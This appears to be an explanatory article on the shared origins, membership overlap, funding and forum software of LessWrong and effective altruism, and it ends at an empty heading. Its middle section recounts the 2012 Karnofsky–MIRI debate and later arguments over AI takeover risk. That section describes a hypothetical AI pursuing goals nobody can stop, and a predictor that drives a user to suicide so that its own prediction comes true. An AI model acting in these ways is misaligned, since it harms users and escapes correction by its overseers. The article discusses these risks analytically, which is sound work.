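# LessWrong and effective altruism: shared origins, shared money and disagreements

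## How the two communities began and how many people belong to both

LessWrong is an online forum about human reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded in 2009. The people who gathered around it and a handful of related blogs call themselves rationalists. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that took shape in the same few years. Its members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. The two communities have since shared members, writers, forum software and donors, and many people in both worry that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. But they started from different questions, and most people who identify with one do not identify with the other, though outsiders often treat them as a single group.

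### The rationalists

The rationalist side began on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson launched in November 2006, according to the history of LessWrong on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Yudkowsky wrote there at length about probability, evidence and the predictable mistakes people make in judging both. In March 2009 he moved these essays to LessWrong as its starting material and grouped them into "sequences", series of posts meant to be read in order. They became the nearest thing the community has to a common text. In LessWrong's 2023 survey, 38% of respondents had read all or nearly all of them. Scott Alexander, who later became a psychiatrist, began contributing regularly soon after LessWrong launched.

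LessWrong covers both epistemic rationality, which means holding accurate beliefs, and instrumental rationality, which means acting in ways that achieve one's goals. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* entry also lists existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, as a shared interest.

Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction, and Alexander moved most of his writing to his own blog, Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). By 2015 activity on LessWrong was a fraction of its peak, and it recovered only after a relaunch in late 2017. Meanwhile, the community had spread well beyond the site. Yudkowsky's novel-length *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* was still the largest source of new readers in the 2023 survey, at 28.5%.

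### The effective altruists

Effective altruism has an older root in moral philosophy. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) partly in response to famine in Bangladesh. He asked readers to imagine passing a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that they should wade in, even if it ruins a good suit. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people who can prevent deaths from poverty with a small sacrifice have the same duty to do it.

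The argument leaves open where the money should go. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld ran into this problem while working in finance. They and some colleagues had looked for good charities and found that the data often did not exist, and in 2007 the two set up GiveWell to do the research full time. In Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much good one salary could do. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, he calculated that an academic who kept living like a student could pay to cure about 42,000 people of blindness over a career, at about £24 each. That implies lifetime gifts of about £1 million. In November 2009, eight months after LessWrong opened, Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a substantial part of their income. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and together pledged $21 million.

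In February 2011, MacAskill and Ben Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Later that year, the two Oxford projects wanted to hire staff and needed a legal parent organization. Seventeen members voted on its name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA). Nobody meant the name for public use, but the whole movement came to be called effective altruism.

### Why neither aim requires the other

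*On my relation to effective altruism*, by Dahlgren, quotes the movement's own introduction, which describes effective altruism as a project to "find the best ways to help others" and carry them out. LessWrong's project is to think better. A person can take up either project without the other. Instrumental rationality concerns how well people pursue their goals, not which goals they should have, so someone can consistently study cognitive bias to run a better business and give nothing away. Likewise, Singer's argument relies on a premise about duty and a fact about what money can buy, and anyone who accepts both can send a monthly donation wherever GiveWell recommends without caring about probability theory.

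Effective altruists still have more reason to adopt rationalist methods than rationalists have to become altruists. A LessWrong user once illustrated this with two charities, a donkey sanctuary with a charming leaflet and a project to engineer farm chickens that feel no pain. A donor who goes by feeling picks the donkeys, but one who asks how many chickens the industry keeps, and what each charity would change per dollar, may well choose the chickens. This gives altruists a reason to want the rationalists' methods, but it gives a rationalist no reason to become an altruist, because the arithmetic only matters to someone who already minds that chickens suffer. Many effective altruists valued rationality early on. In a 2014 survey of the movement, 411 of 813 respondents supported it as a cause in its own right, compared with 579 for global poverty and 422 for "metacharity", meaning work that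 makes other charitable work go further.

### People who wrote for both

Posts about giving appeared on LessWrong almost from the start. In "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately" (2009), Yudkowsky distinguished the warm feeling a good deed brings from the good it does. He advised people to seek each separately, wherever they could get it most efficiently, instead of looking for one charity to supply both. Alexander's "Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others" (2010) compared a donor to an explorer packing for the Arctic on a small budget, for whom every pleasant extra crowds out something needed for survival. MacAskill introduced Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours on the forum in 2012 and argued for funding organisations like them. The next year Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's AI risk organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted "Four Focus Areas of Effective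 Altruism" there, which divided the movement into poverty, metacharity, the far future and animals. The movement's first survey team used this division as the benchmark for their own results.

Less prominent members also took part in both communities. The personal essay *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, drafted in 2025, describes LessWrong as one of the best places to discuss effective altruist ideas before the movement had a name. The writer's first post there, in 2011, was about what people later called earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The writer attended LessWrong meetups in Boston because discussing ideas was fun, and hosted effective altruist meetups to strengthen a movement that seemed to be saving lives. After having children, the writer kept up only the effective altruist meetups.

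In 2013, staff from GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours met staff from MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, at a week-long summit in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### How effective altruists found the movement

The best-known evidence of LessWrong's influence comes from *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, which Hurford, Reese and colleagues conducted in May 2014. Of the 1,146 people who answered the question "Could you, however loosely, be described as an EA?", 813 said yes. Of these, 255 (31.4%) had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than twice as many as through a friend (119). LessWrong also received the most mentions in a separate question about what had drawn people further in, with 316 compared with 267 for GiveWell.

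These numbers are probably too high because the survey recruited heavily from LessWrong. Hurford and colleagues point out that people had shared it there but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours, and that more respondents came from LessWrong than from any other source. It is impossible to tell from the data how much this inflated the numbers.

Recruitment alone is unlikely to explain so large a later decline. LessWrong's share was 9.6% of 2,137 answers in 2019. The figure often cited for 2020 is 8.2%, and *EA Survey 2020* put personal contacts at 16.3% and 80,000 Hours at 12.8%. *EA Survey 2022* again lists LessWrong among the sources that had become less common, and by 2024 its share was 7%. The sharp drop seems to have come around 2016. When *EA Survey 2017 Series* sorted respondents by the year they joined, LessWrong was among the top three sources for every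 year from 2009 to 2015, then fell out of the top five. People were also leaving the forum in those years, but its recovery after 2017 did not restore the old share.

The share of effective altruists introduced through LessWrong fell, but rough estimates suggest that there were at least as many of them in 2019 as in 2014, and probably more. In 2014 Todd estimated that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists in the world, and 31% of that is roughly 310 to 630 people. David Moss, who has worked on the surveys since the first one, estimated 4,700 to 10,000 for 2019, and 9.6% of that is 450 to 960. Meanwhile, university groups, podcasts and above all 80,000 Hours brought in many more people who had never read LessWrong.

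Seven per cent also understates the rationalists' part in recruitment, because the survey lists Alexander's blog as a separate answer. In 2024 another 8.4% named the blog, bringing the combined share about level with that of 80,000 Hours (15.8%). But the blog's share depends partly on how people reached the survey. About one respondent in seven had come through the blog, and when the analysts excluded them, the blog's share fell from 8.4% to 4.6%.

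### How many rationalists are effective altruists

LessWrong's own surveys also measure the overlap, this time among the forum's users. The 2016 edition recruited widely among the blogs and chat groups to which those users had scattered, and drew 3,083 responses. For the question "Do you self-identify as an Effective Altruist?", the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* gives 665 yes and 1,030 no, so 39.2% of those who answered said yes. The figure usually quoted is 21.7% (664 of 3,060), which is a share of everyone who took part and so counts the many who didn't answer the question as a no. The true share for that sample lies somewhere between the two, and the higher figure better describes people who expressed a view.

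The label also covered very different degrees of involvement. Of the respondents, 665 accepted it, but only 314 (18.4%) said they took part in the effective altruism community, and 666 said effective altruism had caused them to make donations they would not otherwise have made.

The 2023 survey had 558 respondents and added a middle option, "sorta", to the question of whether they considered themselves members of effective altruism. Of those who answered, 153 (28.2%) said yes, 188 said "sorta" and 201 said no. The fall from 39% in 2016 mostly reflects the change of wording rather than rationalists leaving the movement, since some of the "sorta" group would surely have chosen yes if they had had to pick. *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* puts the 2024 figure at a quarter. The 2024 results are the newest in LessWrong's *Surveys* index, which also lists a census that opened in December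 2025.

In the 2013 LessWrong survey, 468 of 1,636 respondents (29%) were effective altruists. So the proportion of LessWrong users who are effective altruists has stayed between a quarter and two fifths for a decade, depending on how the question is asked, while the proportion of effective altruists who came from LessWrong fell by about three quarters. Both can be true if effective altruism grew much faster than LessWrong.

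In 2024 a LessWrong commenter who had survey responses guessed that about a third of rationalists are also effective altruists, and that about a tenth of effective altruists are also rationalists. The commenter called the second guess "educated but irresponsible". Both fractions describe the same group of people, so the guesses imply that there are about 3.3 times as many effective altruists as rationalists. For every 1,000 rationalists, 333 would belong to both communities, and those 333 would be a tenth of 3,330 effective altruists. Using the 2024 survey's figure of a quarter instead of a third lowers the ratio to 2.5.

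With a ratio of 3.3, Moss's estimate for 2019 would imply only 1,400 to 3,000 rationalists in the world, fewer than the number of people who filled in the 2016 survey. Either the guess of a tenth is too low or "rationalist" here means something much narrower than "reads these blogs". No survey can settle which, because neither community keeps a membership list. Everyone in these samples saw a link and chose to click it. The call for the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) even includes a plea for responses from readers who do not think of themselves as really rationalists. People who spend more time on a forum are more likely to see its survey, and people active in both communities have two chances to be counted.

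The guess came up in an argument about whether the two groups differ in any way that matters. The commenter thought that sharing so many members, including well-known figures, meant the groups were aligned for most purposes. The reply was that people take on the values of the setting they are in, and that the same person can behave quite differently at a rationalist meetup and at an effective altruism conference. According to *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, the two communities barely overlap in some cities and overlap heavily in others, especially the Bay Area. The Bay Area also had more of the 2014 survey's effective altruists than any other place, ahead of London and Oxford.

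## How concern about AI risk became an effective altruist priority

The most consequential idea to pass between the two communities was that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Holden Karnofsky's change of mind is the best-documented part of how that idea spread, because he explained his reasons both when he rejected AI risk as a cause for donors and when he adopted it. He first heard the argument in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people in the circle around Overcoming Bias. He enjoyed discussing it but did not act on it. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and AI risk was one of its priorities. The organization recommends most of the grants made by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

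### Why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI

In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks that deserved serious discussion, but that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was not a strong opportunity for donors. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate MIRI, and in May 2012 he explained his refusal at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted it only on LessWrong because he thought everyone who would care would see it there. The forum's users voted it up to 329 points, even though it criticised their founder's organisation.

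In Karnofsky's summary, MIRI argued that within 20 to 100 years someone might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It would try to maximise some measure of success, its "utility function", and nobody would be able to stop it. Most possible utility functions leave out nearly everything humans value, so MIRI thought somebody had to work out in advance how to specify a "Friendly" one.

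Karnofsky thought this plan would probably fail. Even if a team proved its design Friendly and 100 of the world's most qualified people checked the proof, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. Cryptographers have spent decades proving systems secure, and they still discover that a proof contained a mistake or relied on the wrong definition of security. The builders of an AGI would have to choose the right values, state them correctly in formal terms and give the AGI an accurate picture of the world, all without any experiments.

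Karnofsky preferred to build AI as a tool instead of an agent. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. In nearly all modern software, programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, so they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky expected AGI to work as a tool by default, and he thought researchers could use a tool to test a set of goals before giving them to any agent. He argued that MIRI was encouraging the more dangerous design by concentrating on agents.

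He also doubted that Friendliness research would matter. He thought specialised AI might change the world beyond recognition before anyone built an AGI, which would make MIRI's work a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet. He gave a probability of over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant. This is compatible with his other 90% estimate, because that one applies only if someone switches on an AGI of the kind MIRI had in mind.

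The rest of the post was about MIRI as an organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and rarely put its abilities to an outside test. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but they lacked the achievements Karnofsky would have expected of such people. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. Supporters often told him that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected that argument and pointed out that Yudkowsky did too. But he called reducing extinction risk a promising cause, and suggested that donors committed to it put their money in a fund and wait.

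### How MIRI answered

Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a machine that only makes suggestions still poses most of the hard problems. No planner can score every possible action, so its suggestions depend on how it searches as well as on what its programmers asked for. The plan is also hard to report, because users can't tell by looking at a DNA sequence whether it would cure cancer. Rewarding the machine for accurate predictions could lead it to make predictions that cause themselves to come true. A LessWrong user had imagined a patient asking such a machine for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine answers that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost.

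Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Cars adjust their fuel mix without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because consulting a person often isn't worth the trouble. He didn't think MIRI had been negligent in failing to discuss tool AI, since it hadn't been the obvious answer for prominent AI researchers either. Whichever design turned out safest, he argued, somebody would need the expertise to judge it, and MIRI was trying to assemble those people. He considered human values complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky, who put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, could know in advance that 100 capable people would all miss something.

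In the comments, Karnofsky made his proposal more concrete using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then act on it. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI makes predictions by combining an enormous number of programs, and that users have no idea what any of them represents. He added that AIXI can only aim at patterns in its own sensory input, so a user could not give it a goal about the outside world.

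Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, conceded much of the criticism of its management in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), and said in the comments that MIRI was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit its accounts. On tools, he mostly relied on Yudkowsky's reply, but added that teams have an incentive to build agents because agents are more useful. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might not be. Karnofsky had already considered a version of this argument. He thought a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent to gain power was unlikely to apply Friendliness theory, so the remedy was security measures.

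The exchange did not change GiveWell's decision. Karnofsky was comparing MIRI with every charity that asks for donations, while Muehlhauser was mostly comparing it with other organisations working on extinction risk.

In 2023 a commenter on the EA Forum judged both sides of the debate over tools and agents "fairly wrong", because AI systems had become more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted but much less like agents than the commenter had expected. Companies have since turned the same kind of model into agents that carry out long tasks, so that judgment needs updating. This development fits Muehlhauser's point about incentives.

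### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky explained his reversal in full in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, and published a summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, in September 2016. He put most weight on a new interpretation of the experts' silence. In 2012 he had assumed that a subject this important must have experts, and that they ignored MIRI because they had a strong counterargument. His best guess was that it had to do with tools and agents.

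After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk or worried about appearing unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Then Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, published *Superintelligence* (2014). Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though more clearly and carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw did not persuade him, and no AI researcher he came across brought up anything like his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from an AI safety conference in early 2015 finally convinced him that no existing field had the relevant expertise, and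 that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

Karnofsky also had technical reasons. In reinforcement learning, programmers train a system by rewarding the results of its actions, and he came to think this might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning also makes it hard to see how a system reaches its answers, and his idea of a tool depended on seeing that. MIRI had become better run, and he had grown to respect the effective altruists he knew, including Nick Beckstead, his housemate and colleague. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part.

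Very little of this is new evidence that AI is dangerous. Karnofsky had accepted since 2007 that very powerful AI was possible and might not share human values. Between 2012 and 2015 he lost his reason for discounting the argument. He therefore changed his mind less than it appears, but the change also depended heavily on his friends' impressions of their colleagues and on his own view that the published criticisms were weak. He was open about relying on these judgments, which an outsider can't easily check.

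Karnofsky also did not adopt the rationalists' whole outlook. In 2012 he rejected the claim that existential risk should outweigh every other concern. In *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he said the right thing to be interested in was global catastrophic risks, a broader category that includes disasters humanity would survive.

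In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund a round of research grants run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Elon Musk had given $10 million. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in 2016, but said at the time that it had strong reservations about MIRI's technical research. In 2017 it committed another $3.75 million to MIRI over three years, after a well-regarded machine learning researcher reviewed one of MIRI's results very favourably.

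### Was AI risk there from the start?

In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that effective altruism always had two messages. In her account, the public and new recruits heard about global poverty, while committed members discussed existential risk and the far future, and the first message lent credibility to the second. She therefore disputes the idea that rationalists won over a movement that had cared about poverty. Her discussion paper for the University of Antwerp draws on 4,836 documents, including 849 from the EA Forum and 242 from LessWrong.

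Her best evidence concerns the founders. Toby Ord has written that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003. They wrote together in 2004, and Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Ord credits Jason Matheny with showing him how to compare charities using public health statistics, and in 2006 Matheny was already presenting reducing existential risk as the most cost-effective way to save lives through donations. Beckstead helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 and spoke to the press about poverty, while his academic work turned to existential risk. In 2012 William MacAskill wrote approvingly that new effective altruists tended to begin with poverty or animals and were often later persuaded by the case for existential risk.

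Ord knew the argument six years before LessWrong opened, so the site can't be the only source of effective altruists' concern about AI. Yudkowsky may still have influenced them. In 2007 Carl Shulman, later one of the thinkers who most impressed Karnofsky, urged readers of Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, to put AI first, and recommended two articles by Yudkowsky. Matheny was inclined to agree but asked for something more rigorous, because people he had sent Yudkowsky's essays to found them too informal. Shulman pointed him to Bostrom. Karnofsky describes the same pattern seven years later, when arguments he had long associated with MIRI were taken seriously once Bostrom put them in a book.

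The labels also make this history confusing. Karnofsky credited "the effective altruism community" with spotting the problem early, but he meant his contacts from 2007, whom he called "pre-effective-altruists". The writing he most associated with them was on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and was mostly about rationality. Many of the same people appear in both versions of the history. Most likely, a small network around Yudkowsky and Bostrom was concerned about AI risk before either community had a name. LessWrong then brought the idea to a much larger audience, and Open Philanthropy's money turned it into a field with jobs.

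Gleiberman is less convincing when she treats poverty as mainly a way to draw people in. The founders' interest in existential risk does not show that it was the purpose of everything they set up. Members of Giving What We Can originally pledged money specifically to fight poverty in developing countries. GiveWell's co-founder heard MIRI's case in 2007 but was not persuaded until 2014 or 2015, and he later directed more of the movement's money than anyone she names as an early believer. MacAskill's 2012 remark was hardly a secret. Gleiberman accepts that the people involved sincerely believe they are doing good. She prioritized posts by leaders and core members and conducted no interviews, so her study is better evidence of what leaders thought than of how ordinary members changed their minds.

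The cause rankings in *EA Survey 2020* fit her account without confirming it. Global poverty was still the highest-rated cause, but its rating had fallen over successive surveys while that of AI risk had risen, and the most engaged respondents were the most favourable to work on the long-term future. This pattern would be expected if the movement drew people in with poverty and then moved them towards long-term causes. It would also be expected if people who spent longer with the arguments found them convincing, or if those who disagreed lost interest and left.

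*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes a survey in which Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people what had been important in leading them towards work on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy's staff chose whom to invite, and a funder is most likely to know people who arrived by routes it already follows. Because the survey covered people who already work on these risks, it also couldn't reach anyone who read LessWrong for years and came away unconvinced.

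### Whether to stop AI or steer it

By the early 2020s AI safety had become a well-funded field, and Yudkowsky thought most of it was failing. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2022) described researchers at companies and universities reporting slow but encouraging progress, and Yudkowsky telling them their clever solutions would not work. He and Karnofsky had nearly swapped positions since 2012, when Karnofsky expected even the best-checked design to end in catastrophe and Yudkowsky asked how anyone could be so sure.

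In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that governments should halt the development of more powerful AI by treaty and put large collections of advanced chips under international monitoring. They reason that developers grow modern AI systems by training them and do not design their goals, so nobody can be confident what goals a superhuman system would have. One of their main analogies is evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced a species that invented contraception.

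MacAskill published a short review that September and called the book disappointing. He thought the analogy with evolution was weak, and that Yudkowsky and Soares assumed, without saying so, that AI's abilities would jump suddenly. In his view, they also treated any misalignment, meaning any gap between what an AI wants and what its makers intended, as if it were catastrophic. He also disliked their proposal for a halt.

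Much of this depends on whether people can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods tested on weaker systems may fail on the first one capable of taking over, and that nobody will get a second try. If progress is gradual, as MacAskill expects, developers will build many intermediate systems, see what goes wrong with them and correct it. Karnofsky had said in 2012 that complex plans usually fail without feedback. Someone who agrees with him could support either side, depending on how much developers can learn about a dangerous AI by studying one that can't yet do serious harm.

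Effective altruist funders have mostly acted as if useful feedback is available. When Open Philanthropy was about to offer grants for better measurements of what language models can do, the grantmaker responsible thought that speeding up AI was harmful, other things being equal, but that the benefits of this work outweighed the harm. To check, the grantmaker surveyed 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing AI risk. Thirty replied, and 25 of them were positive. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's note on his old posts, and has since joined Anthropic, a leading AI company.

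Some people who favour a halt suspect that this closeness to the industry affects who gets funded. After Open Philanthropy turned down AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers start research projects, a commenter on the EA Forum suggested that funding it would have been "political suicide" because of its leaders' public stances. Rose, who leads the team that evaluated the programme, replied that the leaders' part in Stop AI protests had not affected the decision.

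## Two forums on shared software, and a dispute about honest argument

Karnofsky posted his 2012 criticism of MIRI only on LessWrong. Effective altruists later got their own forum, but for most of its history it has run on LessWrong's software. The two sites therefore share much of their design, including the rules for whose votes count most. Their software began to diverge in 2025, when LessWrong's developers converted their site to a new framework, and in 2026 CEA announced an entirely new codebase for the EA Forum.

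### From one codebase to two

Ryan Carey set up the first EA Forum, and CEA took it over in 2017 at his request. Like the original LessWrong, the forum ran on a modified copy of Reddit's code. That code was hard to change, and LessWrong had a spammer who used large numbers of fake accounts to upvote himself and downvote people he disliked. One longtime user recalls that the spammer made a rewrite necessary, not just desirable. In 2017, LessWrong's developers launched a new site built from scratch.

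The EA Forum soon faced the same choice, because its host, Trike Apps, was going to stop hosting it at the end of 2018. CEA considered adapting off-the-shelf forum software, patching the old code, writing a new site from scratch and using LessWrong's new code. It found no off-the-shelf product that suited it as well as LessWrong's software, Trike Apps warned that the old setup was brittle, and writing a new site would have repeated work LessWrong's team had just done. LessWrong's software had few outside contributors, which was a risk, but it had run for nearly a year, and its developers worked near CEA's in Berkeley and had agreed to provide support. The new forum opened in November 2018. Its lead developer said in the comments on *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched* (2018) that CEA had copied LessWrong's code and changed fairly little.

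In 2021 the two teams merged their copies into a single codebase called ForumMagnum. Most components served both sites, though developers could restrict a change to one of them. LessWrong created a section for short, rough posts, and the EA Forum put one on its front page under the name "quick takes". In *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes*, Cheng counts this as one of the forum's most successful changes and notes that LessWrong borrowed from it in turn.

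In 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs LessWrong, converted the site to Next.js, a common framework for building websites. The work took about eight staff-months, and some of Lightcone's staff disagreed with the decision. CEA announced the EA Forum's own move to Next.js on 29 June 2026. It is writing a new codebase and replacing the old site one page at a time. Etherington (2026), in *EA Forum Update*, wrote that LessWrong's method of making very large AI-generated changes to the existing code seemed to have worked well there but would not have been right for the EA Forum. The only reason he gave was that LessWrong is a very different site, with different requirements and plans.

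Etherington wanted to leave the old code because new features and repairs took too long, hosting was expensive, and crashes were slow to fix. CEA now has the equivalent of less than one full-time engineer working on the forum. In July 2023, its online team had eight full-time employees and cost about $2 million a year, though some of that went to other projects. Etherington expects the new site to save between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars a year. The team's average salary in 2023 was about $120,000, so the engineering time matters more than the hosting bill. The first release covered just over 80% of the forum's traffic, and he expected the remaining pages to take 12 to 18 months, so parts of the old code could stay in use until the end of 2027.

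The change seems to have broken one of the links between the sites. EA Forum users can tick a box to publish their posts on LessWrong too. On 3 August 2026 a user reported that the login button for this feature only produced an error. With help from an AI model, the user traced the problem to the new site, which seemed to be intercepting a request that only the old code could handle. The request worked when the user bypassed the new site. Etherington had fixed several other bugs within a day of hearing about them, but the thread contains no reply to this report, so it is unclear whether CEA has fixed the fault. LessWrong's changes had caused similar trouble in 2025, when Cheng warned EA Forum users that crossposting was unreliable.

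### How the voting works

On both sites, votes add up to a karma score for each post, comment and user. Under the scheme that CEA took from LessWrong in 2018, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a new user, two from someone with 1,000 karma and three from someone with 25,000. Users can also hold the button down to cast a strong vote, which is worth 6 points at 1,000 karma, 9 at 10,000 and 13 at 100,000, with a maximum of 16.

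CEA reasoned that people who had contributed a lot should have more say than someone who had just opened an account. It admitted that this was more "elitist", but hoped that the variety of views among high-karma users would stop a few of them from dominating. One commenter worried that nobody really understood how karma affected people's motivation, and that if LessWrong's system was doing subtle damage, copying it would expose both communities to it.

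Weighted voting gives the most influence to people whose past contributions were upvoted, so it can entrench what a community already believes. Both sites try to limit this by letting readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. On the EA Forum, agreement votes have no strong version, so each person's vote counts equally. A LessWrong developer doubted that the agreement vote keeps groupthink out of the quality vote, because people still feel drawn to strongly upvote whatever their own side says.

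Karma can also restrict how often people post. In 2025 the EA Forum adopted LessWrong's automatic limits for users who have low karma or have had recent contributions downvoted by many others. Cheng said that more new users were posting low-quality, AI-generated text. Another user objected that a small, committed group could use the limits to silence people with unpopular views. If fifteen newcomers upvote a comment and two users with 10,000 karma each strongly downvote it, its score is minus 3. The objector suggested requiring about two-thirds of votes to be negative before a limit applies, and letting users appeal to a moderator. Cheng said the team would consider this when it reviewed the limits.

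### What each forum is for

CEA wanted the EA Forum to be the main place where the movement discussed its ideas, with top researchers posting regularly and newcomers learning from them. *Welcome to the new Forum* (2018) called the site "the online hub for figuring out how to do good". Lightcone describes LessWrong as a platform for truth-seeking, which means putting accurate beliefs ahead of loyalty, persuasion or comfort. Under the EA Forum's rules, users should also inform rather than persuade, but the site must also serve a movement that has organisations to publicise and new members to welcome.

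LessWrong is stricter than the EA Forum about what it accepts, especially from new users. In 2025 Cheng said the EA Forum was considering becoming stricter too, and would start by letting moderators take some new users' posts off the front page. Several users were wary, including one who found the EA Forum much friendlier than LessWrong and wanted it to stay that way. When an author posts the same text on both sites, each site's moderators apply their own standards.

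The EA Forum also keeps discussion of the movement apart from other topics. It has had a "community" category since its relaunch in 2018, when CEA wanted new users to come across ideas before arguments about the community. In early 2023 the forum tried giving community posts their own section of the front page. Lizka said these posts had been crowding out other discussions and making the forum feel tense. Of 45 people who answered a survey about the trial, 73% rated the change positively and 16% negatively. Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues (2023) announced in *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)* that the section would stay, though they considered it a stopgap. They had considered exempting organisations' updates, but decided against it because criticism of those organisations would have remained in the section. By July the forum's total use had stopped growing.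 Lizka didn't know why, and she worried most that people might be missing important discussions.

### The charge against vegan advocates

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a science blogger known for checking the citations in nonfiction books, thought effective altruists were failing to meet their own standards of honesty. She argued this in *EA Vegan Advocacy is not truthseeking, and it's everyone's problem* (2023), posted on her blog and both forums. She accused vegan advocates in the movement of spreading falsehoods and making honest investigation harder because they feared where it might lead. She thought most of them meant well and blamed the overall pattern more than any individual. She singled out effective altruists because they had chosen a higher standard for themselves.

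She made a more modest claim about nutrition, that a vegan diet limits what people can eat and that some who adopt it without planning become ill. She knew of young effective altruists who had become ill this way. Using survey data from Faunalytics, a research group that works to reduce animal suffering, she estimated that 20% of vegetarians and vegans develop health problems. She thought this estimate was conservative but accepted that it might be too high. Critics pointed out that it relied on self-reported health.

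Van Nostrand asked one critic whether it was acceptable to share true information about vegan nutrition. By her account, he thought the harm to people who manage the diet badly mattered less than the harm done to animals by eating them. He disputed her summary. Another reader who checked it thought she had misdescribed his view in places and that he had not opposed all discussion of the subject.

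She also argued that nobody can make such a trade-off reliably while discouraging discussion, because it depends on knowing how many vegans become ill. This is a strong argument against keeping the facts from other effective altruists, who need them to decide what to do, but it has less force against advocates who know the facts and don't lead with them.

Some of her other examples concerned weak evidence. One EA Forum post argued for feeding cats a vegan diet, and she checked what looked like its best source, a review of earlier studies. Only four of those studies used blood tests. They covered 39 animals, more than half of which had eaten vegetarian, not vegan, food. The post's author conceded that the review was not strong, cited another paper, and eventually fell back on a theoretical argument about how cats digest nutrients. Van Nostrand said she would have respected that argument if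 he had started with it.

Van Nostrand's complaint about the Adventist Health Study-2, a large study of diet and health, was weaker. She said commenters had presented it as something close to a randomised trial in favour of veganism. One of them replied that she had never described it that way, and that she and the person she quoted had both noted how weak the findings were. Van Nostrand added corrections to her post but stood by her main criticism.

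Her most serious example concerned Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors. In 2015 she and others criticised the figures it had published on the benefits of handing out leaflets. As she remembers it, the organisation admitted that its estimate was flawed but did not publicly disown the numbers until after a hostile article appeared in late 2016. She could not find the original correction in web archives, so the timing is from memory.

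Most of her evidence came from comments on her own posts, and she said she had not tried to find a representative sample. This evidence shows that some advocates argued badly and made the subject exhausting to investigate, but not how common this was among vegans in the movement. Her title therefore claims more than she demonstrated.

### How readers responded

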